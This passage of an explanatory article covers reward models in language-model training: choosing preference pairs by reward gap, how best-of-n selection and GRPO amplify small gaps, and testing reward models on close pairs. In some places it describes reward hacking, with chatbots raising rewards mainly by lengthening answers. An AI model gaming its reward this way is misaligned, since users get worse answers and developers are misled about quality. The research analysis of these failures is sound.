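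Selecting pairs by a large reward gap alone was less dependable. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on 10,000 extra pairs. With direct preference optimisation, the model scored 31.4 on Arena-Hard when the extra pairs were selected for large reward gaps, and 35.0 when they were ordinary pairs. With SimPO, a variant of the method, the selected pairs gave the higher score, 32.6 against 28.5. The selected pairs also used newly generated prompts, so the gaps may not explain the whole difference.

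In these experiments a reward model supplied both the labels and the gaps, so a large gap reflects only that model's confidence. Huang and colleagues give an example where it scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the alternative. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs chosen for the largest gap under one reward model could be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped pairs that were difficult for a language model, which is not the same as dropping near-ties. They trained models on half of the data, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and removed the pairs with the highest loss. A pair that a model scores as an exact tie has a loss of 0.69, so the pairs with the very highest loss are those where the model prefers the labelled loser. Removing the high-loss pairs raised win rates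 on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 per cent over ordinary direct preference optimisation.

Mislabelling does not seem to be the main cause of the harm, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent of pairs did not help. Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs are too difficult for the model to learn from. Their argument is supported by the best share of the data to keep, which rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. A dataset filtered for today's model could therefore lack fine distinctions that a larger successor could learn.

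Developers can also keep near-ties but reduce their influence on training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) does this by estimating the probability that each pair is a tie and weighting the pair accordingly. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the training pairs with exact ties, the method scored 68.5, compared with 51.6 for the training method RE-PO. PLC-DPO was much less sensitive to real disagreement. On MultiPref, its average tie probability was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie.

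These results favour clear pairs when the aim is a higher win rate on general benchmarks, but none shows that a model trained mainly on clear pairs handles close ones well. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that the crucial comparisons in reasoning are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses. Dropping close pairs may also remove a growing share of the data as chatbots improve, because near-ties become more common, as they did for Llama 2.

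### What optimisation does with a small gap

A small reward gap can decide what a chatbot writes. In best-of-n selection, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a gap of 0.01 decides the choice just as a gap of 10 would. Suppose the true scores of 16 answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, both normally distributed. On average, the selected answer's reward will be 0.56 above the mean, but its true score will be only 0.06 above the mean, so nine tenths of the apparent gain is error. Without those errors, the true gain would average 0.18.

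Reinforcement learning can turn a small bias in the reward into a large bias in the model's outputs. In the length example, the longer and slightly worse answer has a reward 0.2 higher, and judges prefer it 55 to 45. With τ at 0.1 in the earlier formula, training multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the better one by e², or about 7.4. With τ at 0.05, it multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55.

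Small gaps can also make training very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the rewards that a model gives to a chatbot's likely answers, which equals half the average squared gap between two of them. They prove that the time needed to raise the average score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3).

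If every gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls to a hundredth and this lower bound becomes 4.6 times as long. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a chatbot more slowly than a less accurate one with larger gaps.

Many developers avoid this slowness by rescaling the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, generates a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. With two answers, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards are 0.1 and 0 or 10 and 0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the advantages preserve only the sign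 of the gap between the two rewards.

The division also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when rewards are noisy, the minimum error in a prompt's update grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of a chatbot's answers when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry model. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

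*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from training a recommender, in which a suggestion that matches the choice of one person out of 40 can receive the same advantage as one that matches all 40. Training broke down in one such run, but another model trained normally with an added control on length. The paper describes the problem as a worst case.

If a developer leaves the rewards unscaled, small gaps may have very little effect on training. Rescaling gives small gaps as much influence as large ones, whether or not they are real, so it is safe only to the extent that the differences within each group are real. The direction of a small gap may also be easy to reverse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far a reward model's weights would have to move to reverse the sign of an answer's advantage.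 Other things being equal, a smaller advantage takes a smaller change.

### Why accuracy on clear pairs is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose a test has 90 clear pairs and 10 near-ties, and the longer answer is better in half of the near-ties. A reward model that ranks every clear pair correctly and always picks the longer answer in a near-tie scores 95 per cent. If reinforcement learning then produces answers that are mostly close in quality, this model will reward little except length.

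Similarly, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised rewards largely by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. It also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better chatbot.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of training results. Nine reward models had benchmark accuracies between 49.8 and 68.5 per cent. Chatbots trained with these models using PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and their scores had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy (−0.26). For best-of-n selection the correlation was 0.71, but it falls to about 0.35 without the least accurate model.

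Some benchmarks include harder distinctions. RM-Bench, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes it, tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without favoring a more polished style. This test is useful but partial, because errors that the designers inserted have a known right answer, whereas many close pairs differ in tone, emphasis or judgment.

A fuller test would need repeated human judgments on close pairs that the reward model has not seen in training. The developer could create some pairs by making small, known changes to answers, such as correcting one date, and add natural pairs that divided raters in a pilot study. This would be better than picking pairs with small gaps in the model's scores, which would leave out close pairs that the model wrongly scores far apart.

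Testing whether the reward model does better than chance takes the fewest judgments. If the majority's favourite in each pair wins 55 per cent of the time, a perfect reward model would match 55 per cent of new judgments, and guessing would match 50 per cent. About 780 judgments are usually enough to tell the two apart, and each can come from a different pair.

If the model matches only 51 per cent of judgments, however, the developer can't tell whether the model is poor or the pairs are exact ties. Repeated judgments of the same pairs help to distinguish the two. At a choice rate of 55 per cent, two judges agree 50.5 per cent of the time, half a point more than for an exact tie. With 10,000 judgments spread over 5,000 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is 0.7 points, too large to detect that difference. With 100 judgments on each of 100 pairs, it is only about 0.1 points, because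 every judgment can be compared with 99 others. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a choice rate between 30 and 70 per cent to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the rate and the confidence required. They consider this too expensive for a whole training set, but a test set can be much smaller.

The developer could use the same judgments to check whether the reward gaps are the right size, by grouping the pairs by gap and comparing the choice rate each gap predicts with the observed rate. If the observed rate for pairs with a gap of 0.4 matches the rate predicted for a gap of 0.2, the model exaggerates small differences by a factor of two. Asking some judges twice and allowing ties would also distinguish pairs that people disagree about from pairs that nobody can tell apart.

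To check for length bias, she could present each small improvement in two versions, one where the better answer is longer and one where it is shorter. If the reward model picks the better answer only when it is longer, its accuracy on close pairs depends on length. The judges may share this bias, so she should score the model on these pairs against the known improvement, not the judges' vote.
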